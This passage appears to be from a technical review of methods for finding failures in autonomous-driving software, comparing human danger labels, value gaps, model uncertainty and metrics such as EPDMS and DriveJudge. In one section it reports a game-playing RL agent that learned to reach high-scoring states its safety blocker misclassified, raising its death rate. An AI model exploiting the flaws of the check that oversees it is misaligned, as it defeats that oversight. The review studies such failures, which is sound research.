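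With smaller errors, the improvement varied widely across ten repetitions. The standard deviation of the crash rate was 14 percentage points, slightly more than the average crash rate. But the most likely crash that the search found was at least as likely as before, so the extra guidance did not reduce realism. This is an advantage over a reward that drops the likelihood term.

Moss's classifier was also more than 98% accurate, but its task was easy because the distance at the end of a drive almost determines whether there was a crash. Human labels can contain information that outcomes leave out. For example, a car that follows 2 metres behind another at highway speed without crashing counts as safe in Moss's data, but a person would probably call it dangerous.

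Real crashes are another source of training data. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on a large set of ordinary driving records, then refines it on a small set of crashes, with the vehicles' paths estimated from video. It replaces the hand-made scores in two existing scenario generators with this model, to choose hostile manoeuvres that are both risky and realistic. Unlike simulated crashes, these actually happened, but the estimated paths add some error.

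Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, do without a trained classifier. Their tool, Foresee, works from drives that ended safely:

1. It finds the vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the ego vehicle or crossed its path.
2. For those that did not cross, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate and checks whether the new path would come too close to them.
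3. It ranks the near misses and cuts a short scene around each of the riskiest.
4. It runs these scenes again with a different vehicle model or steering angle for the nearest road user.

In tests on the CARLA driving simulator, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle, a learned failure predictor, and 129% more than a random choice of moments. Naziri and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier trained on human labels. Their result still makes human labels harder to justify, because a forecast from positions and speeds needs no labelling and already finds useful near misses. To justify the labelling, people would have to recognise dangers that such a forecast does not detect.

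### Learning from interventions

Saunders and colleagues obtained their labels by having a person supervise an agent as it learned to play a game. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person blocked it and a safe action took its place. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Each label recorded whether the person had blocked a given action in a given state. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called a *blocker* took over supervision.

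The blocker, like the danger classifier, learned by minimising cross-entropy loss. Because one missed catastrophe was worse than many needless interventions, Saunders and colleagues set a low threshold for blocking. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier blocker for Road Runner worked well at first, but after about 16 million frames, the agent had found high-scoring situations that the blocker misclassified. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

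This matters for failure search because an AST solver also optimises against a fixed classifier. The solver can exploit harmless states that the danger classifier labels dangerous, whereas a game-playing agent benefits from catastrophic actions that the blocker labels safe. False alarms alone are not enough, because the solver must still cause a real crash. But among the runs that crash, it may select those with many harmless steps that the classifier scores too highly.

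The variance term is supposed to prevent this, but it is too weak, and it does nothing when the classifier is confidently wrong. With a learned predictor of failure, searching for the starting condition with the highest predicted risk may lead to one where the predictor is wrong. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) instead draws a random batch of starting conditions, tests the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new batches until it finds a failure. For the blocker, Saunders and colleagues suggest collecting more labels when the agent begins to reach new kinds of states. For a danger classifier, people would label some of the states the search found, and the tester would then retrain the network.

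The choice of states also affects how much a classifier learns from each label. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) compares blockers trained on 500 to 2,000 supervised steps in a small navigation game. Blockers were on average 20% more accurate when their training data came from an agent that planned with a model of its surroundings than when it came from an agent without one. Labels can also be useful for more than one system. Saunders and colleagues' Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one trained to seek catastrophes. A tester could reuse a danger classifier after each software update if it transferred equally well, but highway traffic is much more varied than Pong.

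Intervention labels can also come too late to mark the decisive mistake. Saunders and colleagues included only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, and they note that some driving accidents cannot be avoided that late. If the mistake was to enter a junction too fast, a label made when the human intervenes several seconds later misses it. A person who labels recorded drives can go back and mark the earlier state.

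The training method in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) most often replays moments when a human took over from the driving system, followed by near misses. It identifies near misses with a score that combines time to collision, uncertainty about the road's curvature and the unfamiliarity of the scene.

### Asking a different question

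Labels depend on what people are asked to rate. Spielberg and Azaria also proposed training a model on human ratings, because scoring every state in a long training run would be too much work. A trainer would rate a sample of states, and the model would generalise to the rest. But the trainer would rate how much the choice of action matters, not how dangerous the state is, so the boxed-in car would still get a high score.

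Spielberg and Azaria left the rating model for future work but tested a criticality formula written by a person. In Pong, the criticality value rose as the ball approached the agent and was zero when the ball moved away. The agent that used this formula matched the computer opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard deep Q-learning agent. An agent that used the variance of its own Q-values learned more slowly than the one with the human-written formula. The experiment only tested learning in a simple game and did not involve finding crashes.

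In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), labellers answer the more specific question of whether the path chosen by the driving software adds a threat compared with an expert driver's path. They can abstain if they cannot explain what the expert did. This separates the software's mistakes from danger caused by other traffic, but it requires an expert's path for every scene and careful training of the labellers. Du and Driggs-Campbell's yes-or-no label is much easier to collect, but it does not distinguish a reckless ego vehicle from a careful one surrounded by reckless drivers.

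Some newer proposals are intended to save human time. In *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing*, Chia, Kang and Timperley (2025) argue for involving a person while a program learns to tell good robot behaviour from bad. They expect this to take less work than labelling everything and to be more accurate than learning without labels, but so far they offer only a conceptual framework.

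Language models can now write the risk assessments, which was hardly an option when Du and Driggs-Campbell presented their method in 2021 (as cited in *CORTEX-AVD*, 2025). In *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026), a language model receives a description of the traffic and explains what caused the hazard, how it is developing and how the driver should respond. A later step checks its answers against validated outcomes. The description also includes automatic reminders, for example that the time to collision is short or that the car ahead is braking hard. A classifier trained on such assessments may therefore partly reproduce the traffic formulas that the human labels were meant to improve on.

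## Do human labels find more dangerous behaviour than the vehicle's own signals?

Du and Driggs-Campbell ran the one experiment that tried both human labels and the value gap, searching for crashes with each of their three rewards. Crashes found with the human-label reward were preceded by more unsafe driving than those found with the heuristic reward, while the value-gap reward was barely better than the heuristic. But the experiment was small and did not compare the human-label and value-gap rewards directly. Other researchers have found much better warning signals in driving software than the value gap.

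### Three searches on one highway

The test took place in Highway-Env, an open-source simulator, on a straight three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. The researchers tested a deep Q-network that they had trained to drive fast and avoid collisions. Monte Carlo tree search controlled the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle. The three searches differed only in the reward for each step before the end of a run. One used the distance to the car ahead, another used the value gap, and the third used the danger classifier's score with a small contribution from the distance.

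The researchers needed a measure that none of the rewards used, so they calculated the percentage of states in each failure trajectory that RSS classes as unsafe. In a 40-step run, 21% is about eight unsafe steps and 32% is about thirteen.

Du and Driggs-Campbell expected this measure to suit the heuristic reward because both concern the distance to the car ahead, but RSS also takes speed into account. With the parameters of the earlier worked example, the safe distance is 79 metres when both cars travel at 30 m/s and 14 metres when they travel at 10 m/s, so a 40-metre gap is far too short at the higher speed and ample at the lower one. The heuristic gives both scenes the same score, but the danger classifier receives the vehicles' velocities and can learn the difference.

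The value-gap reward slightly raised the share of unsafe states. The distribution was similar to that under the heuristic reward, with two peaks in similar places. Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that Q-values alone are not enough to guide a search towards dangerous driving.

The researchers tried the human-label reward from two starting arrangements of the traffic. In both, the peaks of the distribution moved towards higher shares of unsafe states, and the worst trajectory had a larger share than the worst one under the heuristic reward. In one arrangement, the median share rose from 21% to 32%. The researchers describe this as an increase of about 50%, which is the relative change; the absolute change is 11 percentage points.

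People also labelled every state in the failure trajectories from the heuristic and human-label searches, and they called a larger share dangerous in the human-label trajectories. This result is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because the human-label search was rewarded for reaching states that people were likely to call dangerous.

The fresh labels are still a useful check because they would have shown whether the search was merely exploiting the classifier's mistakes. The high share suggests that the classifier stayed reliable during the search, at least on this highway. Nobody labelled the value-gap trajectories, so the result doesn't show how people would compare the two definitions of a critical state.

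### What the crashes looked like

Du and Driggs-Campbell also describe one typical trajectory for each reward, taken from a peak of its distribution:

| Reward | Dangerous behaviour by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | Drives fast and too close to the car ahead; changes lane and ends up too close to another car |
| Value gap | Makes three unsafe lane changes, one that leaves too little space and two that force another vehicle to brake abruptly |
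| Human label | Follows too closely and cuts in front of other vehicles, with more dangerous moments than in either of the other runs |

The human-label run also had smaller minimum gaps and higher speeds. It combined mistakes that appeared separately in the other two runs, as a tester would hope from a broader definition of danger. But it is a single run, and the value-gap run seems to have started from a different arrangement, because its distribution had two peaks while the other two had one.

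The value-gap run is better than the small change in the RSS figures suggests. Forcing another driver to brake is a serious fault, and the heuristic run contained no example of it. A reward based on the distance to the car ahead does not reflect danger from behind, but the value gap does if the network has learned that a lane change can cause a collision.

Du and Driggs-Campbell say that the human-label reward finds a more diverse set of failures, because the share of dangerous states varies more from run to run. That is weak evidence of diversity, because one car might tailgate for 20% of a run and another for 60%, and a developer would learn about the same fault from both. Counting the different mistakes in each set of trajectories would have been a better test. More generally, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active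 Learning* that failure searches typically optimise an explicit cost function and often overlook the causes and variety of the failures they find.

### How much the experiment proves

The comparison between human labels and the value gap is indirect, because each reward was compared with the heuristic rather than with the other. The human-label reward improved on the heuristic by more, so human labels probably do better on the RSS measure. But the starting arrangement also affects the results, and can change the distribution from two peaks to one. A fair comparison would run both rewards from the same set of starting arrangements and plot the results together.

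It is also unclear exactly what the researchers counted. They usually describe the measure as the share of states that are unsafe under RSS, but they call the rise from 21% to 32% a rise in "improper response". These are different, because a state can be unsafe under RSS even when the ego vehicle responds properly. The search controls the surrounding traffic, so it could raise the share of unsafe states simply by crowding an ego vehicle that drives carefully. The sampled trajectories suggest that the ego vehicle did drive badly, but the histograms alone cannot show whether the rise came from its driving or from the traffic.

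The share of unsafe steps can also rise because a run is shorter. A 10-step run with four unsafe steps has a share of 40%, while a 40-step run with twelve has a share of only 30%, although it contains three times as much unsafe driving. Du and Driggs-Campbell don't report the lengths of the runs. They also don't report how many crashes each search found or how long it took, so the results concern how bad the driving was before a crash, not how efficiently each reward finds crashes. They report no significance test. Trajectories from one search tree often share their opening moves, so even a large number of them would contain less independent evidence than it seems.

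The human-label reward may have done better than the other two because it had more information about the scene, not because people recognise danger well. It is the only one of the three that uses the commands the nearby vehicles are about to carry out. The most important missing comparison is with the same network trained on the same states, but with labels that record whether an RSS violation or a crash occurs within the next two seconds. If that network did as well, the human labels would be unnecessary.

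The researchers trained classifiers on datasets of increasing size and found that performance levelled off after what they call a "reasonably tractable" number of labels. They don't say how often the labellers agreed or how long the work took, so a tester can't tell whether the improvement would justify the labelling effort on another system.

The tested driver was also very simple, whereas many current systems work from camera images and plan a continuous path. A simple driver may make more elementary mistakes, which people can easily recognise. It may also have inaccurate Q-values, which would put the value gap at a disadvantage. A stronger driver would not necessarily solve this problem, because even with better Q-values the value gap would still give a false alarm for the boxed-in car.

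### Disagreement between models as a guide to training

Besides the value gap, a tester can use the driving software's model uncertainty, such as the disagreement within Hoel and colleagues' ensemble. *Mining the Long Tail*, by Antonio Guillen-Perez, compares uncertainty with other measures of criticality, but for training driving software rather than testing it.

Guillen-Perez used *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from recorded drives instead of by trial and error. The recordings covered more than 100,000 Waymo scenes. Most show routine driving, so an agent gets little practice with emergencies if it samples every moment equally often. Guillen-Perez scored each moment's criticality and trained the agent more often on moments with high scores.

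The uncertainty score came from five *scout models*, simple networks trained to imitate the recorded drivers, each on a different 80% of the data. The score at each moment was the variance of their acceleration predictions plus the variance of their turning-rate predictions, so it was high when some models predicted braking and others predicted speeding up.

The other scores used hand-written danger rules or the rarity of the human driver's action. The agents then drove in simulated versions of scenes that they had not seen in training:

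| Moments that the agent trained on more often | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform sampling) | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| None, with imitation added to the training | 14.0% | 24.0% | 64.5% |
| Those that the danger rules scored highly | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Those with a rare human action | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| Those where the scout models disagreed | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |

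Sampling by disagreement cut the collision rate by almost two thirds compared with uniform sampling. The improvement is large against either baseline, but the row with imitation may be the fairer one because Guillen-Perez describes imitation as part of training all the agents.

The ranking among the three scores is much less certain. Every rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would be an unlikely coincidence with the 1,000 test scenes the paper reports. The rates may be rounded, or they may come from only 200 scenes. With 200 scenes, there would be 11 collisions for disagreement, 16 for the danger rules and 32 for uniform sampling. The difference between 11 and 16 could easily be chance, but the difference between 11 and 32 is very unlikely to be chance.

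The danger rules were also unrepresentative of scene measures such as time to collision, so this result is not good evidence against those measures. Guillen-Perez combined five measures, with 47% of the weight on distance from the centre of the lane, 40% on abrupt changes in speed or direction, and only 5% on closing in on another road user. A car drifting within its lane on an empty road could therefore score as more dangerous than one heading straight for a pedestrian.

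The study only partly addresses the question of human labels. A moment that is useful for training may not be one where the finished system fails. The scout models were also separate from the agent that Guillen-Perez tested, so their disagreement indicates that a scene is hard to imitate, not that this agent is unsure. Nobody labelled any scene as dangerous, and the rarity score is based on how people drove rather than how they judged the scene. The study does show that a signal from models can identify useful moments without any labelling, so a method that needs human labels should outperform it.

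### Learning from differences between software and drivers

Human driving can also supply labels for a failure predictor. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, split about 150,000 short driving sequences recorded in Switzerland into three equal parts. They used the first part to train a network to predict the driver's speed and steering angle from a front camera. They then ran this network on the second part, recorded where its predictions differed from the human driver's actions, and trained another network to forecast these differences. They kept the third part for testing.

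Using separate parts of the data matters because a network makes unusually few errors on the part it was trained on. A predictor trained on those errors would underestimate how often the network fails on new roads.

A moment counted as a failure if the steering or speed error exceeded a threshold at any point in the next two seconds. The strictest thresholds were 5 degrees of the steering wheel and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The researchers then compared three ways for a hypothetical car to choose when to hand control to a person: when the predicted risk was highest, at regular intervals, or when the driving network was most uncertain.

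They measured uncertainty with *dropout*, which switches off different random parts of a network on each run so that its answers vary. The trained predictor clearly beat both alternatives.

Hecker and colleagues give exact figures only for the comparison with regular handovers. When a person drove 25% of the time, the gain in safety was 19% with the strictest thresholds and 154% with the loosest. The gain seems to be calculated from the failures that remain after the handovers, because it reaches 350% at 40% human driving, which would be impossible if it were calculated from the failures removed. On that reading, handing over the riskiest quarter of the drive removed about 70% of failures with the loosest thresholds, while regular handovers removed 25%.

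The predictor's advantage over dropout is the more relevant result here. Hecker and colleagues attribute it to having trained their predictor for the purpose, whereas uncertainty is a by-product. This could also explain much of the difference between the danger classifier and the value gap.

But many of these failures were not dangerous. The driving network often failed at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver wanted to go. A car that turns left when the person went straight on has a large steering error but may be safe. The labels measure how far the network departs from one person's driving, so they need no extra human work, but they also count harmless differences as failures.

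### How well uncertainty predicts failures

Uncertainty has done better in tests with simulated failures. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested dropout and ensembles on lane-keeping software. They caused failures by changing the weather and lighting and by damaging the software. Their data covered more than 70 simulations and 250 failures.

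The method needs no examples of failure. It records uncertainty during normal driving, sets a threshold above that level and warns when uncertainty exceeds it. The two techniques predicted most failures several seconds ahead. They detected 6% to 15% more failures than two earlier monitors: SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar camera images, and ThirdEye, which analyses where the network directs its attention. Ensembles detected most failures without false alarms.

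This result is strong, but the failures were of a kind that is easy to detect. Snow at night looks nothing like the sunny roads in the training data, and Grewal and colleagues tested only whether the car left the road. In traffic, a dangerous scene can involve only ordinary cars in ordinary weather, and uncertainty is then a less precise guide to danger.

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 moments of highest uncertainty as a driving system completed a set of simulated routes. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. Seven included a collision, and another nine included unsafe behaviour such as cutting into traffic or stopping for no reason. The researchers could see no cause for the uncertainty in the other 17 of the 100.

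Seven collisions in 100 moments is probably far above the average for the whole drive, but 84 of the moments contained no collision or other unsafe behaviour. A search that treated every peak in uncertainty as critical would spend much of its time on scenes the car handled well, though some of these may be close enough to a failure to be worth testing in varied forms.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Centaur* (2025) reports results for the Hydra-MDP planner with an entropy-based measure of uncertainty. At a low threshold, the measure flagged 75% of failures and classified 62% of all cases correctly. At a high threshold, it classified 83% correctly but flagged only 11% of failures. The higher accuracy is misleading, because a monitor that rarely gives a warning is right about nearly all the safe cases. A search reward can use the uncertainty directly, without a threshold,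 but it still depends on uncertain states being dangerous.

### Looking inside the software

A tester with full access can also train a monitor on the driving network's internal activity. In *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the monitor uses the network's representations of other road users, the ego vehicle and the map. It learns a weighted sum for each and combines the results into one risk score. The labels come from simulated drives. Every moment in the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route is labelled positive.

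The researchers tested the monitor on three modern systems that drive from sensor data. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random moment before a failure than to a random other moment, was 83% to 87%. The best of the three simpler monitors, which measures how much the car's plans and controls have changed recently, had an AUC of 72% to 81%.

Good ranking did not always mean better warnings. With thresholds fixed in advance, the simpler monitor warned before 60% of DriveTransformer's failures and the internal monitor before only 44%, with similar false-alarm rates. But Liang and colleagues found the internal monitor better on the other two systems.

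Internal access may not explain its success. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined VAD, one of the same three systems, on recorded drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning data had an AUC of 87%, while one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path had an AUC of 92%. Adding the internal data to the second monitor gave no statistically clear improvement.

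One objection is that the planned path is part of the definition of the error. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other kinds of failure, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, which depend on information about the surroundings that the simpler monitor did not have. The internal data again made no clear difference. But the cars in the recordings followed the human driver's path whatever VAD planned, so the test leaves out mistakes that build up as the software drives.

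This is encouraging for methods that work from outside the driving network, such as Du and Driggs-Campbell's classifier. Having no access to the network's internal activity may be only a small disadvantage. In both of the 2026 studies, the successful monitors learned from examples of failure, and neither study needed people to label danger. What a monitor learns to predict may therefore matter more than whether it has access to the network's internal activity.

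Forecasts from positions and speeds remain competitive too. The near-miss search by Naziri and Stocco found more failures than SelfOracle and was 1.42 times as fast. Grewal and colleagues also beat SelfOracle, but at giving warnings during a drive rather than finding new failures, so the two results don't show which approach would make the better search.

### Using uncertainty as the reward

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using uncertainty as a search reward. Its simulated vehicles are trained together and all controlled by the same network. Half of them only drive to their goals, while the other half also earn a reward for making the three nearest vehicles more uncertain.

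To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the network five times with dropout. They add the spread of its value estimates to a measure of how much the runs disagree about what to do. The reward is the change since the previous step:

reward = average over the three nearest vehicles of (uncertainty now − uncertainty one step earlier)

As with Moss and colleagues' closure rate, rewarding the change removes the incentive to prolong a situation, so a vehicle earns no reward for staying near others that are already confused.

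Marvi and colleagues then checked whether uncertainty corresponds to failure by dividing about 113,000 drives into ten equal groups, ordered by uncertainty. In the least uncertain group, 1.0% of drives ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish. In the most uncertain group, 15.0% did, 14.8 times as many. The overall failure rates imply that the most uncertain group contained roughly 40% of all failures, so a tester who looked only at that group would miss more than half. The analysis ranks whole drives, so it does not show how long before a failure the uncertainty rises.

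The reward does seem to lead the network into danger. In three example scenes, it avoided collisions when driving normally but had them when it was switched to seeking uncertainty. Vehicles trained with the reward reached their goals more often than vehicles given ordinary training, but their collision rate on Waymo scenes was higher, at 2.25% compared with 1.92%. On two other datasets, the collision rates were almost the same with either kind of training.

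Uncertainty is clearly better than the value gap for finding failures. The boxed-in car's situation is routine, so a well-trained network should have low uncertainty there, and the reward would correctly be small. A competent driver rarely experiences unavoidable collisions, so uncertainty will often be high in them, though this isn't guaranteed. Human labels are still better for hazards like the unrecognised ambulance, which a person watching the scene could label as dangerous.

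## How well do computed safety metrics agree with human judgement?

Several studies have asked people to rate drives that a computed metric had also scored, to test whether people notice things the metric misses. The metrics agree with people more often than expected by chance, but far from always. Much of the disagreement concerns context, such as whether there was anything to hit when the car left its lane, or whether it had a good reason to leave.

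### Leaving the lane

In many simulated tests, the car passes if it stays in its lane and fails if it leaves. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, compared this rule with the judgement of 50 people. Each person watched drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA, first on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset, both from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting they rated a drive without obstacles and then one with obstacles, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

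People rated the passing drives as safer. In a random pair of one passing and one failing drive, the passing drive has the higher rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUC of 0.66). The rule therefore captures part of what people mean by safety but leaves a lot out.

Obstacles account for some of the rest. Among drives in which the car left its lane, a drive without obstacles outranked one with obstacles 71% of the time (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). Among drives in which the car kept to its lane, this happened only 56% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.06). The lane rule cannot make this distinction because it fails any car that leaves its lane, whether the car rolls onto empty grass or hits something. One participant called a drive onto the grass unsafe but not very unsafe, because nothing there posed a threat.

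The obstacle result is probably somewhat exaggerated. Several participants mentioned that the car had hit an obstacle, so they may have rated it lower because of the collision and not because of the added risk. The drive with obstacles also always came second, and the statistical test treats repeated ratings by the same 50 people as independent. Thirty-seven of the 50 worked or studied in computer science, so the group may not judge as ordinary drivers would.

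People using the headset gave slightly lower safety ratings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). This is useful for anyone collecting danger labels, because an ordinary screen is much cheaper and faster to use.

A more serious problem is that the lane rule passes some obviously unsafe drives. Birchler and colleagues give two examples of their own, which people did not rate. In one, the car stays in its lane while running a red light. In the other, it ignores a sharp-edged speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid posts. Birchler and colleagues partly blame the rule for checking only a single point in time, and they suggest a longer window. That might help with the speed bump, but a metric with no information about traffic lights would still miss the red light.

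### Which measurements follow people's ratings

A finer measurement than "in or out of the lane" might agree better with human judgement. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) looked for such measurements in research on human drivers, including studies of tired or distracted driving. They found 126 metrics and kept 26 that suited their simulator.

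The researchers then recorded a neural network, DAVE-2, driving on three simulated tracks. To get bad driving as well as good, they also recorded deliberately damaged copies of the network, called *mutants*. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, and 63 people rated the quality of the driving from very low to excellent. After dropping the questionnaires on which people agreed least, the researchers had average ratings for 96 clips.

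Thirteen of the 26 metrics correlated significantly with the ratings across all tracks. A negative correlation in the table means that people gave lower ratings when the measurement was higher:

| Measurement | Lake track | Jungle track | Mountain track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
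| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Average steering angle | −0.55 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

The average distance from the lane centre had the strongest correlation with the human ratings, at −0.64, and accounts for about 41% of their variation. Agreement with any one person's ratings would be lower, because averaging several people's ratings removes some of their individual differences.

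The last row shows that a metric may not carry over from one road to another. On the lake track, people gave lower ratings when the average steering angle was larger, but on the jungle track they gave higher ones, and both correlations were significant. The jungle track has narrow curves, where a car that hardly steers is unsafe. Pooling the tracks almost completely hides these correlations.

Jahangirova and colleagues also turned the metrics into a pass-or-fail test. For each metric, they set a limit that the undamaged network rarely or never exceeded, and a drive failed if it exceeded any of the limits. They tuned the limits on DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tried them on a different network. The tests caught 73% to 100% of the mutants, depending on how many false alarms were allowed (0% to 7%). The researchers had already removed every mutant that crashed or crossed a line, so small changes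 in driving style can reveal damaged software before it does either. But nobody rated these drives, so the result doesn't show that people would have objected to them.

The study also did not test time to collision, headway or any other measure of surrounding traffic, because the simulated car drove alone. People judged how well the car followed its lane, so it is unsurprising that a lane-following metric agreed with them. Such agreement is harder to achieve in traffic, where good driving sometimes means leaving the lane.

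### Rules that should not always apply

One widely used metric for driving in traffic is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which belongs to the NAVSIM benchmark. It scores a planned path, typically four seconds long, by combining separate rules, each of which gives a number from 0 to 1:

EPDMS = (product of the hard rules) × (weighted average of the soft rules)

The hard rules cover causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. The formula multiplies their scores, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The soft rules cover time to collision, progress along the route, lane keeping and comfort.

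If this score reflected good driving, trained human drivers should get nearly full marks. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this in *DriveCritic* using NAVSIM's recordings. The drivers averaged 1.00 for avoiding collisions and for time to collision, but only 0.87 to 0.90 for lane keeping and 0.87 to 0.88 for progress. The lane-keeping rule gives a zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if the driver is moving over to pass a stopped vehicle. The progress rule compares the car with a planner that doesn't account for context, so it penalises a driver who has a good reason to slow down.

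Song and colleagues then paired the human driver's path in such scenes with a computer-generated alternative that balanced lane keeping and progress differently. An author with more than five years of research experience in the field chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS matched that choice in only 41.4% of them, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

That figure makes the formula look worse than it is. The researchers picked scenes in which the human driver had scored badly on lane keeping or progress, and the author preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%. The formula was bound to do badly because it marks human drivers down in these scenes. Always choosing the human driver's path would also have done slightly better than DriveCritic, a model the researchers trained to make such choices, which achieved 76.0%.

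### Letting a model choose the rules

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the formulas but let a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, decide which of them apply. The system, developed at NVIDIA, scores a drive in three steps:

1. The model receives four frames in time order. Each shows the view from the front camera beside a map seen from above, with the car's path drawn on both.
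2. For each of seven rules, the model answers "Useful" or "Questionable". Its instructions are not to judge whether the car broke the rule, only whether the rule is a sensible test in this scene.
3. Ordinary code calculates the score from the rules that the model marked as useful, and ignores the others.

Suppose a car crosses a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck. It scores 0 for driving direction, a hard rule, 0 for lane keeping, a soft rule, and 1 for everything else. With equal weights, the four soft rules average 0.75, and multiplying by the 0 for driving direction makes the total 0. If the model marks both broken rules as questionable, the total becomes 1. People called a drive of this kind reasonable. But they called another drive unreasonable because the car stayed in the opposite lane for too long, so to match their judgement the model has to apply both rules there.

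This division of labour makes sense because vision-language models are poor at judging exact distances, while a formula can measure them but cannot account for why the car is where it is. In one left turn, a model that scored the driving directly missed that the car had strayed from its lane. DriveJudge applied the lane rule and gave the drive 0.70.

To train and test the system, Sun and colleagues started from a public collection of more than 300,000 driving clips. They calculated the rule scores for the human drivers and picked out stretches where the scores were low. Annotators then answered yes or no to whether the driving was reasonable in that situation, and gave a short explanation. This produced 33,577 two-second samples from 10,732 stretches, and the annotators judged 15.3% of the samples to be failures.

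The verdicts don't include which rules apply, so the researchers inferred this. If people called a drive reasonable but it scored below a set limit on a rule, the researchers labelled that rule "does not apply". In every other case, they labelled it "applies". After training the model on these labels, they used reinforcement learning on pairs of paths from DriveCritic, rewarding the model whenever it gave the higher score to the path that a person had preferred.

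The inferred labels have a drawback for safety testing, because they can discount close calls that a tester looking for failures would want to keep. If the annotators accepted a driver's close call as reasonable, the training label marks time to collision as irrelevant in that scene. This conflicts with the written instructions, under which the collision rules always matter when other road users or obstacles are visible.

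The system also drops the traffic-light rule from EPDMS, and no choice among its seven rules (lane keeping, driving direction, drivable area, time to collision, collisions, progress and comfort) can make up for the omission. The annotators marked one driver as unreasonable for going straight through a red light. If the junction was otherwise empty, all seven formulas could give that driver full marks, as the lane rule does in the example from Birchler and colleagues.

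### What training on human verdicts achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the methods on 1,083 samples, of which 23.3% were failures. The AUC here measures how well each method ranks reasonable drives above failures:

| Method | Trained on human verdicts? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS, with every rule always applied | No | 57.67% |
| GPT-5.4, asked for a score | No | 48.59% |
| Gemini 3.1, asked for a score | No | 56.61% |
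| Simple classifier | Yes | 58.39% |
| Vision-language model that gives a score directly | Yes | 68.67% |
| DriveJudge-2B (2 billion parameters) | Yes | 77.95% |
| DriveJudge-8B (8 billion parameters) | Yes | 78.90% |

The simple classifier was trained directly on thousands of human danger labels but beat the fixed rules by less than one percentage point, so collecting such labels evidently doesn't guarantee a good metric.

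They are not useless either, because this classifier was weak. A ready-made network turned the images into a list of numbers, and the classifier, a logistic regression, could only take a weighted sum of them. It had no direct access to speeds or distances. A full vision-language model with fine-tuning reached 68.67% without using any rules, about 10 points more. The classifier was also better than EPDMS at ranking failures above other cases. Its average precision, which measures this, was 33.3%, compared with 26.3% for EPDMS, 23.3% for guessing and 59.0% for DriveJudge-8B.

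Adding the rules helped only when the model choosing them could interpret the scene. DriveJudge-2B did about 9 points better than the fine-tuned model that scored drives directly. But when the simple classifier chose the rules, its AUC fell to 55.11%, below EPDMS with every rule switched on.

The danger classifier of Du and Driggs-Campbell lies between these designs. It can't interpret the wider scene, such as why a truck has stopped, but it receives positions and velocities as numbers, so it doesn't have to extract them from a picture. The nearest comparison would be a small network trained on the same verdicts, with the seven rule scores and the vehicles' positions and speeds as its input, but Sun and colleagues did not try one. If such a network came close to 78%, most of DriveJudge's advantage would come from good measurements and not from the language model.

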